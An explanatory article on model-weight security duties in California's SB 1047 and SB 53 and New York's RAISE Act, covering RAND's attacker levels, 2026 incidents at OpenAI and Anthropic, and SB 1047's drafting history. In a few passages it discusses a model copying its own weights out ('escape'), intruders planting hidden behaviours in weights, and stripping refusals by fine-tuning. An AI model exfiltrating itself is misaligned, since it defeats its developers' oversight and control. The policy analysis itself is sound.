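# Model-weight security in California and New York frontier AI law: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

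## Why model weights need protecting, and the three bills that addressed it

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each contains a provision on the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that are set during training and needed to run a model. SB 1047 would have required developers to secure the weights. SB 53 and the current version of the RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a description of how they secure the weights, and to follow it.

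### What a copy of the weights gives a thief

SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A large language model has billions of weights or more, which start as more or less random values. During training, software runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. After a great many steps, the weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored on disk as very large files.

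*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singled out the weights because they concentrate the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into a model. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. An attacker might infer the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so generating the text of a 100,000-word book would cost under 70 cents. Newer models have long overtaken the ones these figures describe, but theft is attractive because running a model costs far less than making one.

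A stolen copy also lacks most of the developer's safeguards. Developers screen requests and answers and cut off users who break the rules, but these controls run on the developer's servers and don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A stolen copy keeps that training, but whoever holds the weights can train the model further to remove the refusals. SB 1047 covered this possibility in its definition of a "post-training modification," which includes the removal of safeguards against hazardous misuse.

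Exfiltration, the copying of weights out of a developer's systems without permission, is also hard to undo because nobody can recall a file that has spread. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. An intruder may also change the weights on the developer's own systems, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour, and the developer would then be running the altered model. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, and RAND observed that guarding particular copies then has no value.

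### Exposure from the first stages of training

The weights exist from the first step of training, and developers routinely save copies, called checkpoints, so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks or months of work. A checkpoint from late in training is close to the finished model. It may be more dangerous if stolen, because developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests near the end. Testing then takes more time before any release, and some models are never released.

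Those internal models may come to matter most. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the value of the leading models to come increasingly from automated research inside the laboratory, more than from serving customers. Their draft standard lists the work that needs direct access to weights: training, running the model, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and research into its internal workings. All four can happen before release, including running the model, which staff do when they test it or use it internally. A speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still have weights on their laptops, but expected developers to confine weights increasingly to data centres.

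Model weights are harder to steal because they are large. RAND put the storage needs of frontier models in the terabytes, so a copy is slower to move and easier to notice than a short document. Thiergart and colleagues build on this by proposing a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, for example, one terabyte would take about 93 days to transfer. Such a limit would still hold if an intruder had defeated every software control, but it would also hamper developers who train one model across several sites.

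### Who might take them

Outside attackers must break in, perhaps through software that a company has failed to update or through a supplier's product. Insiders, such as employees and contractors, already have some access, and may act for themselves or because they have been bribed or extorted. State-backed groups can use both routes at once and can be patient. SB 1047 used the security profession's term for such attackers, "advanced persistent threat", meaning an adversary with expertise and significant resources that combines cyber, physical and deceptive methods to establish itself inside an organisation's systems. These categories can overlap, since a state may place its own candidate in a job at the target company.

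RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and catalogued 38 routes to the weights, most of which attackers had already used in real attacks. The experts rated eight of the routes as probably out of reach for all but the two most capable classes of attacker. They broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk but diverged much more on what states can do. RAND's ratings of state capabilities are rounded summaries of opinion rather than measurements. These ratings may be too low, because many of the national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

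RAND used this work to derive five security levels, each defined by the attacker a system at that level should withstand. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 their top-priority operations. The main development since then is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working with AI companies, issued in March 2026. It describes the level 5 attack more concretely, as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. None of the three bills adopts the RAND scale.

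The scale ranks attackers by their resources, and AI is making some of those resources easier to obtain. In the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, expects AI models to increasingly strengthen less-resourced adversaries. A much smaller group may therefore now be able to mount an attack that only a criminal syndicate could have mounted in 2024.

### Two incidents in October 2026

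Two cases that became public within two weeks of each other involved leading developers. Neither is known to have exposed weights.

In the first, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports the allegations in the criminal complaint. The device was found on September 30, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Security footage showed the engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to enter, half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room and filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him. The complaint does not state what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. He has pleaded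 not guilty, the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November 2026.

As of October 13, with the FBI's investigation still open, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights, source code or customer data. A hidden recorder is a poor tool for stealing terabytes of weights. It is better suited to stealing the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, some of which can be conveyed in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to this kind of information. A law on weight security does not address most thefts of it, even when they help a rival build a comparable model.

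In the second case, Cathedral, a security startup only months old, disclosed on October 26 that its AI agents had taken under 12 hours to find ways into the internal business systems of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents entered through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral said they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems and said the agents never reached source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

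The two companies disagree about how much the intrusion proves. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of leaving some of its testing undisclosed. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also told the *Washington Post* that the startup had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to a supplier's. If so, Anthropic's better-defended software withstood those attempts. An unnamed Trump administration official told the same newspaper that if a new startup could do this, "potentially, the Chinese aren't far behind".

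RAND counts an attack as a success only if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, and nothing public indicates that the Cathedral attack did. Internal messages could still help a later attacker impersonate a colleague or identify the staff with access. In both cases, the public assurance about the weights comes from the company that holds them. Outsiders have little else to go on, which is one reason legislators became interested in what developers do, and say they do, to keep weights safe.

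### The three bills and their dates

The first of the three bills was California's SB 1047, which the Assembly passed on August 28, 2024 and the Senate passed on August 29. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and it never became law. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them.

The Assembly passed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to the final text by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's bill record, *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

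New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. Legislators introduced those changes in a separate bill, called a chapter amendment, on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The amended text is the current one and applies from January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley gives these dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

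Chapter amendments are common in New York. The governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot rewrite it. If she wants changes, she can agree on them with the legislature's leaders and sign the bill as it stands. The bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws, and the legislature passes a second bill to amend that chapter as agreed. For about three months, New York therefore had a signed RAISE Act that the governor and legislative leaders already intended to replace. Commentary from that winter may describe either version, and the two differ considerably on weight security.

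### A duty to protect and a duty to disclose

The three bills produced four texts, which differ mainly in which of two kinds of legal duty they impose. Under a duty to protect, the law sets a standard that the developer must meet. SB 1047 would have imposed this kind of duty by requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections, suited to the model's risks, before training began. A developer with inadequate security would have broken the law regardless of what it had published.

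A duty to disclose requires the developer to publish a description of its security practices. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also require the developer to follow what it has published, but compliance is judged against the developer's own text.

Conduct that satisfies one duty can therefore violate the other. A developer might let researchers keep unreleased weights on ordinary laptops, say so in its published document and do what the document describes. It would probably fail a duty to protect, but on this point it could satisfy a duty to disclose. A second developer might promise that two employees will approve every transfer of weights, then let one employee approve them alone. A court might well find its remaining defences reasonable, but the developer would have broken its published commitment.

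Each approach has a weakness. People can disagree about what counts as "reasonable" protection, and a court may settle the question only after a theft, so developers have little certainty about what is required and the ruling comes too late to reassure the public much. A published commitment is easier to compare with what a company did, but a vague one leaves little to enforce, and a very detailed one may help attackers.

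The RAISE Act as passed falls between these positions. Like SB 1047, it required a written safety and security protocol. It also set a standard for the protocol's cybersecurity provisions, so developers would not have been entirely free to set their own standard. The chapter amendment removed that standard and brought New York's text close to California's.

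## SB 1047's duty to protect the weights

SB 1047's security requirement was a single sentence, section 22603(a)(1) of the enrolled bill (the final version that both chambers passed and sent to the governor). Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to put in place reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections would have had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from highly capable attackers. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court ever interpreted this sentence. Its meaning depends on the definitions around it and on how California law uses similar words elsewhere.

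The bill would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

The sentence protects "the covered model" and does not mention weights. This probably makes little difference, since a thief cannot copy a model's weights without access to the model. The bill's definition of a safety incident does mention them, listing theft, inadvertent release and escape of the model weights.

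### Protection before training begins

The duty would have arisen before the weights held anything worth stealing. At that point, the developer would have been securing the computers that run the training, the storage for checkpoints and the accounts of staff who can reach either. The early start makes sense, because an intruder already inside the network when training begins can take each checkpoint as it is saved.

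It also meant that the developer had to predict whether its model would be covered. The bill measured cost at the start of training, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average market prices for cloud computing. A developer planning a run just below 10^26 operations would have had a reason to comply anyway, because if it later extended the run, it would already have missed the deadline.

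The same rule covered large fine-tunes, because the bill's definition of "developer" treats them as a form of initial training. A company that downloaded someone else's covered model and planned to fine-tune it above both thresholds would have had the same duty for its own version before fine-tuning began.

The security duty would have applied whether or not the developer released the model. Other parts of section 22603, such as the assessment of whether a model could cause critical harm, would have applied only before the developer offered the model to others or used it for something beyond training and evaluation. The security clause sets no end date, but it extends to later versions of the model, and a separate provision requires the developer to re-evaluate its protections every year, so a developer could hardly have dropped them once training was under way.

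### What the protections had to prevent

The protections had to be "administrative, technical, and physical". These terms are common in security law, and California's Senate Judiciary Committee used them to describe another bill, on personal information held by deployers of high-risk AI. SB 1047 gives no examples of the three types. A rule that two employees must approve any transfer of weights is an administrative protection, encrypting the stored weights is a technical one, and a locked and guarded server room is a physical one.

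Requiring administrative, technical and physical protections would have kept a developer from relying on software alone. Encryption, for example, would not have stopped the engineer who allegedly hid a recording device in an OpenAI conference room.

The clause then lists what the protections are meant to prevent. "Unauthorized access" fits an outside intruder better than an employee who is allowed to use the weights for work and copies them to sell, because the company authorized the employee's access. "Misuse" covers the employee's copying.

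The phrase "unsafe post-training modifications" concerns tampering. The bill's definition covers any change in a model's capabilities, for example by connecting the model to tools, as well as the removal of safeguards. That would cover an intruder who plants a hidden behaviour and an employee who strips the refusals from an internal copy. It might also cover customers, because some developers let them fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers. A customer could weaken the model's refusals this way while the developer still controls the resulting version.

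Two cases fit the list poorly. In the first, an attacker publishes misleading text online in the hope that developers will collect it as training data. This requires no access to anyone's systems, and it probably does not "modify" a model that does not yet exist. In the second, a model copies its own weights out of the company. The definition of a safety incident includes "escape", but the security clause has no matching word, so a court would have had to treat the copying as a kind of unauthorized access to apply the clause.

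### Copies under the developer's control

The clause covers the model itself and "all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". Derivatives include unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that the bill names derivatives because, under an earlier draft, a developer could have copied its model onto other hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both the original and its derivatives, so the duty extends to backups and the copies that serve customers.

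The duty would have covered only copies under the developer's control, a limit that matters most for openly released weights. A developer that planned to publish its weights would have owed the full duty until the day of release, and a leak before then could have revealed inadequate security. Publishing the weights would not have breached the clause, because access that the developer grants to everyone is not unauthorized. After release, the clause would not have required the developer to protect the copies on other people's computers, because they would have been derivatives outside the developer's control.

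The duty to protect the weights would still have applied to the developer's own copy after the weights were published. Keeping that copy secret would serve no purpose, but an intruder who replaced the official download with an altered version could reach everyone who trusted it. Other provisions of the bill would have governed the decision to publish. They required reasonable care to keep covered models and their derivatives from enabling critical harms, with no exception for copies that had left the developer's control.

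The security clause leaves some room for a stricter reading because it uses the words "controlled by a developer" only once, after it mentions derivatives. The bill's definition of a full shutdown uses them twice, once for the model and once for its derivatives. A lawyer could therefore argue that the developer must protect the model itself wherever it is. The definition of a derivative weakens this argument because it includes unmodified copies, and every downloaded file is one.

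Contemporary readings of the shutdown rule also point towards the narrower view. The committee wrote that its amendments to that rule excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. The blogger thezvi likewise concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers of open models need not shut down copies they do not control. Neither was discussing the security clause, but it would be odd to require a developer to guard a copy it had no duty to shut down.

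The bill does not define "controlled." A developer that places its weights with a cloud company so it can serve customers may control the weights by contract, but not the company's buildings or staff. The clause would probably have led developers to write security terms into such contracts.

The definition of a derivative also appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covers copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A cheaper fine-tune would then be neither a new covered model nor a derivative. Legislators cannot have intended this, since most fine-tuning is cheap and developers routinely do it to prepare a model for release. thezvi read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for cheaper fine-tunes, and a court would have had good reason to agree.

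### Security suited to the risk and the attacker

The protections had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model". The law firm Pillsbury (2024) read this as allowing developers to set different levels of security for models with different risks. Two models that cost the same to train could need different protection if only one could help someone make a biological weapon. But the developer had to choose its protections before training, when it could judge the model's abilities only by extrapolating from earlier models.

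The relevant risks include harm that a thief might later do with the weights. The bill's definition of critical harm covers a harm only if the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model caused or materially enabled it. Because the list includes storage, a developer could not have argued that harm done with stolen weights was solely the thief's responsibility.

The risks also include those "from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". Most such attackers are states, but the bill's definition does not require this, so a criminal group with enough skill and money could qualify. The definition also covers an adversary that has not yet taken anything and only wants to "place itself in a position to do so in the future". A developer would therefore have needed to search for dormant intruders as well as watch for large files leaving its network.

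A developer that planned only for level 3 on RAND's scale, the highest level not designed to stop government agencies, would have left out the main kind of attacker the clause names. Whether the clause would have required level 4 or 5 depends on how "reasonable" is interpreted.

### How a court would have judged reasonableness

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of American negligence law. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in that situation. Calvin, who wrote the overview, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. According to thezvi, judges and juries ultimately decide what the term means after hearing the arguments and expert witnesses, and the standard involves weighing the cost of a precaution against its benefit.

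The best-known statement of that weighing is a formula that the federal judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a control lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point, and a theft would cause an average of $500 million in damage. The control would then be worth adopting at a cost of up to $5 million a year, including the value of researchers' lost time. Courts seldom have such numbers, and nobody has reliable ones for the theft of weights, but the formula shows why a slow and costly control can be reasonable for a dangerous model and excessive for a harmless one.

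Section 22606(b) lists four considerations for deciding whether a developer exercised reasonable care, and calls them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol, the written plan that the bill required;
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
- how the protocol and its implementation measured up against those of other companies with similarly capable models;
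- how thoroughly the developer looked into, recorded, assessed and managed the risks of critical harm.

It is unclear whether these factors apply to the security clause. They concern "reasonable care as required in Section 22603". Several provisions of that section use the words "reasonable care", but the security clause requires reasonable *protections*, and courts often presume that legislators who chose different words meant different things.

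The better argument is probably that the factors apply. Section 22603(a)(8), in the same list of duties, required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against critical harms. The word "other" suggests that the earlier measures in the list, including cybersecurity, are also matters of reasonable care. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would meet all its obligations under the bill, so assessing its quality would include assessing how it dealt with security. A court that rejected this reading could still have considered the same facts as ordinary evidence of what was reasonable.

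Comparison with other developers would have been especially important because only a few companies train models of this size. If one of them kept its weights on isolated machines and another let staff copy them to laptops, the second would have had to justify its weaker security. The comparison helps less when every company is lax, but since the factors are not conclusive, a court could still have found the whole industry's security unreasonable. Hand established in 1932, in a case about tugboats without radios, that an entire trade may lag behind what prudence requires.

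Under Section 22603(i), developers "shall consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), California's Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setting organisations. thezvi calls this a weak standard that helps determine what is reasonable without obliging anyone to follow the guidance. A developer could have read a NIST document, rejected part of it and still complied, though it would have been wise to write down its reasons.

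SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue guidance by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The guidance could have included detailed requirements under the duties in section 22603, so the agency could have recommended particular security controls or a level on a scale such as RAND's. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, would have had to approve the guidance.

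### "Reasonable security" in California's data-protection law

California already uses a similar standard for personal data. According to a bill digest from the California Legislature (2019), the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets consumers sue when someone steals or gains unauthorized access to their unencrypted personal information because a business failed to maintain reasonable security "appropriate to the nature of the information". Like SB 1047, the CCPA pairs "reasonable" with "appropriate" and ties the level of security to what is at stake.

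The CCPA rule makes a business liable for a breach only if the breach resulted from its failure to keep reasonable security. Courts have said less about what counts as reasonable security, partly because data-breach suits usually settle before a judge has to decide. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a developer with inadequate protections would have violated its duty even if no one had stolen anything.

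Regulators and legislators have tried to define the phrase more precisely. In 2016 California's Attorney General said that a business lacks reasonable security if it omits any applicable item on a published list of 20 standard controls. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1035* (2019) analysed a bill that would have counted a programme as reasonable security if it reasonably conformed to either NIST's framework for critical infrastructure or its Special Publication 800-171, which covers sensitive government information held by contractors. The bill did not become law.

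California has since added a cybersecurity audit requirement for some businesses that handle personal information. The security firm TrustedSec's *CCPA update cybersecurity requirements part 2* explains that the requirement applies only to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data processing.

These precedents would have given courts a minimum standard for SB 1047. A developer could hardly have defended omitting controls that are standard for customer records when protecting weights worth far more. The precedents would have been less useful for deciding how much more a developer had to do, because lists of standard controls mainly address common attacks, whereas SB 1047 named advanced persistent threats. NIST Special Publication 800-172, a supplement to 800-171, contains enhanced requirements against that kind of adversary. Under section 22603(i), a developer would have struggled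 to justify not considering it.

### The checks on the duty

A developer's security is largely invisible from outside, so the bill added several ways to find out whether the protections existed.

| Check | When | Who carries it out | What the public would see | What the Attorney General would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | In place before training, reviewed yearly | The developer, with senior staff responsible for compliance | A redacted copy | The redacted copy, and the full text on request |
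| Re-evaluation of protections | Yearly | The developer | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| Audit | Yearly from January 1, 2026 | An outside auditor | A redacted report | The redacted report, and the full text on request |
| Statement of compliance | Within 30 days of first use beyond training and evaluation, then yearly | The chief technology officer or someone more senior | Nothing | The signed statement |

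SB 1047 combined the duty to protect the weights with a duty to disclose. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A rule that two named roles must approve every export of weights could have met that standard, but a promise to use industry-leading security would not have. The developer also had to implement the protocol as written, so a developer with excellent security could still have violated the bill by departing from its own protocol.

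Developers could redact the published copy only where "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that is confidential under state or federal law. A developer might have redacted most of the passages on weight security, since a precise account of the defences would help an attacker. The Attorney General could have asked for the full text, which the bill exempted from California's public records law. Calvin expected the audits to help ensure that companies redacted appropriately.

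The auditor would have seen unredacted material and assessed compliance with all of section 22603, including the security clause. The audit report would have had to identify any instances of noncompliance and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. Pillsbury pointed out that the audit requirement applied to all developers of covered models, whether or not their models could cause critical harm. Thezvi, who supported the bill, considered the audit the first of its requirements that someone might reasonably call an added cost, though probably an affordable one compared with a $100 million training run.

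Audits would have started a year before the Government Operations Agency's January 1, 2027 deadline for issuing binding audit requirements, so the first auditors might have had only the general best practices of their profession to work from. The bill also mistakenly refers auditors to regulations under section 11547.6(d), which covers the computing thresholds, instead of 11547.6(e), which covers audits.

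A senior officer would have had to sign the company's statement of compliance. The officer would have had to describe how they had verified compliance, which materials they had reviewed and which third parties they had relied on. They would also have had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

This check was weaker for models that stayed inside the company. Using a model internally, for example to write the company's software, would have triggered the first statement. The yearly statements would have been due only while the model remained in commercial or public use, or available for it, and it is debatable whether internal work counts as commercial use. The audit requirement did not depend on commercial or public use.

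None of these checks would have required an official to approve a developer's security in advance. The Attorney General could have read the documents and gone to court, but no state agency would have inspected the data centre.

### Can a company be required to resist a state?

Because the bill named advanced persistent threats, it was open to the objection that no private company can keep a patient, well-funded state out of its network. Every network depends on software and people, and a determined attacker can exploit both. Intelligence agencies, defence organisations and banks have suffered intrusions despite spending heavily on security. The SL5 Task Force's target date for withstanding the top operations of leading states is 2028 or 2029, years after the bill would have taken effect.

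Many of RAND's interviewees reported that most state attacks of this kind stay secret, so the companies also lack the information they would need. A developer would have had to plan its defences against an adversary whose methods only governments can see. After a theft, a court would know which path the attacker had used, and closing that one path would look easy in hindsight.

A state attacker could also enter through suppliers' software, as Cathedral did at Anthropic. Security vendors' contracts commonly disclaim or cap liability, so the AI developer bears most of the loss if a vendor's product fails. The bill's audit requirement would have added another supplier that an attacker could impersonate or infiltrate, and staff are likely to open a file that appears to come from their auditor. Foreign competitors would have borne none of these burdens.

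Section 22603(a)(1) of SB 1047 required developers to implement reasonable protections against unauthorized access, but it did not require those protections to succeed. If a government had broken through defences that were reasonable and suited to the risk, the developer would not have violated the clause. A developer with careless security would have violated it even if no attacker had noticed.

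Under this reading, naming state-level attackers would still have made it hard for a developer to justify leaving out defences on the ground that they cannot stop a state. Such defences may slow the attacker down, reveal its presence or, like a cap on outgoing data, limit what it can take.

The point about suppliers also has a partial answer, because developers of $100 million models are large customers who can negotiate terms, choose between vendors and buy insurance. An insurer can demand better products as a condition of cover. Security vendors would make poor insurers, because one flaw in a widely used product could produce claims from all their customers at once. But even large customers often fail to negotiate such terms, and insurance does not recover stolen weights.

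One version of the objection, written when the bill was about to go to the governor, quoted an outdated text of the clause that lacked the word "reasonable". The word is missing from the June 2024 text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, but the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows it in both the August 22 text and the enrolled bill. Even the June text required only protections that were "appropriate in light of the risks", so it did not make a developer liable for every theft. But without the word "reasonable", a developer would have found it harder to argue that a particular defence was beyond its means.

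That argument would have mattered most for a model so dangerous that no company could protect it adequately. The enrolled clause required protections that were both reasonable and appropriate to the risk. On a strict reading, a developer could not have started training a model if the best protection the developer could reasonably provide still fell short of the risk. The bill's instruction that courts construe it liberally to achieve its purposes gives that reading some support. On a milder reading, the developer would have complied by doing what was reasonable. The committee's description of the bill favours the milder reading, since the committee called the requirements "not onerous" and said the bill prohibited the use of models only in extreme cases.

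## How California moved from requiring protection to requiring disclosure

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between its introduction on February 7, 2024 and its final passage that August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). Every version kept a duty to protect model weights, though the amendments changed who owed it, which threats it named and what the state could do about a breach. Only after the veto did legislators replace it, in SB 53, with a duty to disclose.

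### The first draft

Senator Scott Wiener's original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have required developers to prevent unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification, as well as "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, or inadvertent release or escape of the model weights". The protections would have had to be appropriate to the risks, including those from advanced persistent threats, but the clause did not contain the word "reasonable".

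Some developers would never have owed this duty. Before training, a developer could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as enabling a weapon that causes mass casualties. A model qualified if it would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked such capabilities. A developer that could not make this finding before training could still make it after testing the finished model, which would have ended the security duty. The exemption would have spared developers the cost of securing harmless models, but a mistaken finding would have left a dangerous model without the protection the bill otherwise required.

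The first draft also let the state define good security. It created a Frontier Model Division within California's Department of Technology and required developers of non-exempt models to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from the Division and NIST as well as industry best practices. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Division would also have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, accredited outside assessors and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The Division could therefore have written binding rules on storing and moving weights.

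The wording of the security clause stayed the same through the spring. In its April 16 text, the California Legislature renamed the safety finding a "limited duty exemption". By June 5, the Legislature had lowered the standard for that exemption from ruling out a hazardous capability to giving "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked one.

The June 5 text also narrowed which models the bill covered. Earlier drafts covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that could be expected to perform about as well. The new text dropped the similar-performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. A developer that found a cheaper way to reach the same capabilities would no longer have had to secure the model, although a thief would have gained just as much from stealing it.

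### More models and fewer named threats

The Assembly's privacy committee, which heard the bill on June 18, made the largest changes to the clause. Its amendments removed the limited duty exemption, so the security duty applied to every covered model, and extended the duty to copies and other derivatives under the developer's control. They also deleted the list of threats to the weights. According to the California Legislature's analysis for the hearing, the amendments as a whole would "clarify and strengthen" the bill.

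Most of the deleted words were probably redundant, since theft is already a kind of unauthorized access or misuse. But "escape" had covered a model that copies itself out of the company, a case the final clause fits poorly. "Inadvertent release" had covered an employee with proper access who uploads the weights to a public website by mistake. A court could still have treated the upload as a failure to prevent unauthorized access by everyone who downloaded the file, but the first draft covered it explicitly.

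The committee also replaced "unsafe modification" with "unsafe post-training modifications". The old phrase clearly covered an intruder who corrupts a model halfway through training, but the clause could now be read to protect only finished models. The committee weakened that reading by removing "after the completion of training" from the definition of a post-training modification.

The list of threats remained in the bill's definition of a safety incident, which determined what a developer had to report, but that definition narrowed too. In February, any theft of a covered model's weights counted. In April, it counted only if the model had no exemption, and from June only if the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Under the June wording, a developer could have argued that it didn't have to report the theft of a model that seemed harmless.

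Until June, a separate provision barred developers of non-exempt models from beginning training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The committee deleted this provision too. A court deciding whether the security clause required a developer to abandon a model that no company could adequately protect would have seen that legislators had considered an express ban on training and removed it. This favours the milder reading of the clause, under which reasonable protection was enough.

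Guidance lost its binding force in the same round, as developers now had only to "consider" it.

The word "reasonable" was not in the committee's June text but had appeared by August 22. The legal news site LexBlog reported that the last round of amendments appeared to affect only the membership of the Board of Frontier Models, so the word must have been added on July 3 or August 19. August 19 is more likely, because that round also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" as the bill's general standard.

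| Version of SB 1047 | Models under the security duty | What the protections had to prevent | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, February 7 | Over 10^26 operations, or similarly capable, unless exempt | Unauthorized access, misuse, unsafe modification; theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of weights | Appropriate to the risks |
| June 5 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, unless exempt | The same | Appropriate to the risks |
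| Committee amendments, June 18 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus large fine-tunes; no exemption | Unauthorized access, misuse, unsafe post-training modifications | Appropriate to the risks |
| Enrolled, September 3 | The same, but fine-tunes only if they also cost over $10 million | The same as in June | Reasonable, and appropriate to the risks |

### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

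By July, industry opposition centered on the state's power to act before anything had gone wrong. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had objected since the spring, called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government (CalChamber, 2024). OpenAI made a similar argument in an August letter and added that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

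The federal argument is stronger for weight security than for most of the bill. The attackers the clause named are mainly foreign intelligence services, which federal agencies are chiefly responsible for countering. But Congress had passed no comparable law, so deferring to the federal government left weight security to the companies for the time being.

Anthropic took a middle position, offering in a July 23, 2024 letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee to support the bill if legislators amended it. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for a state agency to prescribe methods, because the agency might well choose the wrong ones. It wanted developers to write their own safety and security protocols and to be liable if a poor one led to a catastrophe. A court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic therefore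 asked legislators to remove the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill and to sharply narrow the state's power to enforce the bill before harm occurred.

This reasoning applies better to tests for dangerous capabilities than to security. Researchers were still developing those tests in 2024, but security specialists had used access controls, encryption and insider monitoring for decades. A regulator could have required these controls for model weights without relying on unsettled science, though it would have struggled to specify which further measures would stop a nation-state from stealing the weights.

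Anthropic got much of what it asked for. In mid-August, Wiener announced amendments that removed the Division, and the final bill made the quality of the protocol one factor in judging reasonable care. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that legislators also dropped criminal penalties for perjury, leaving only civil penalties for false statements to the authorities. Wiener said the amendments addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" but did not grant every request.

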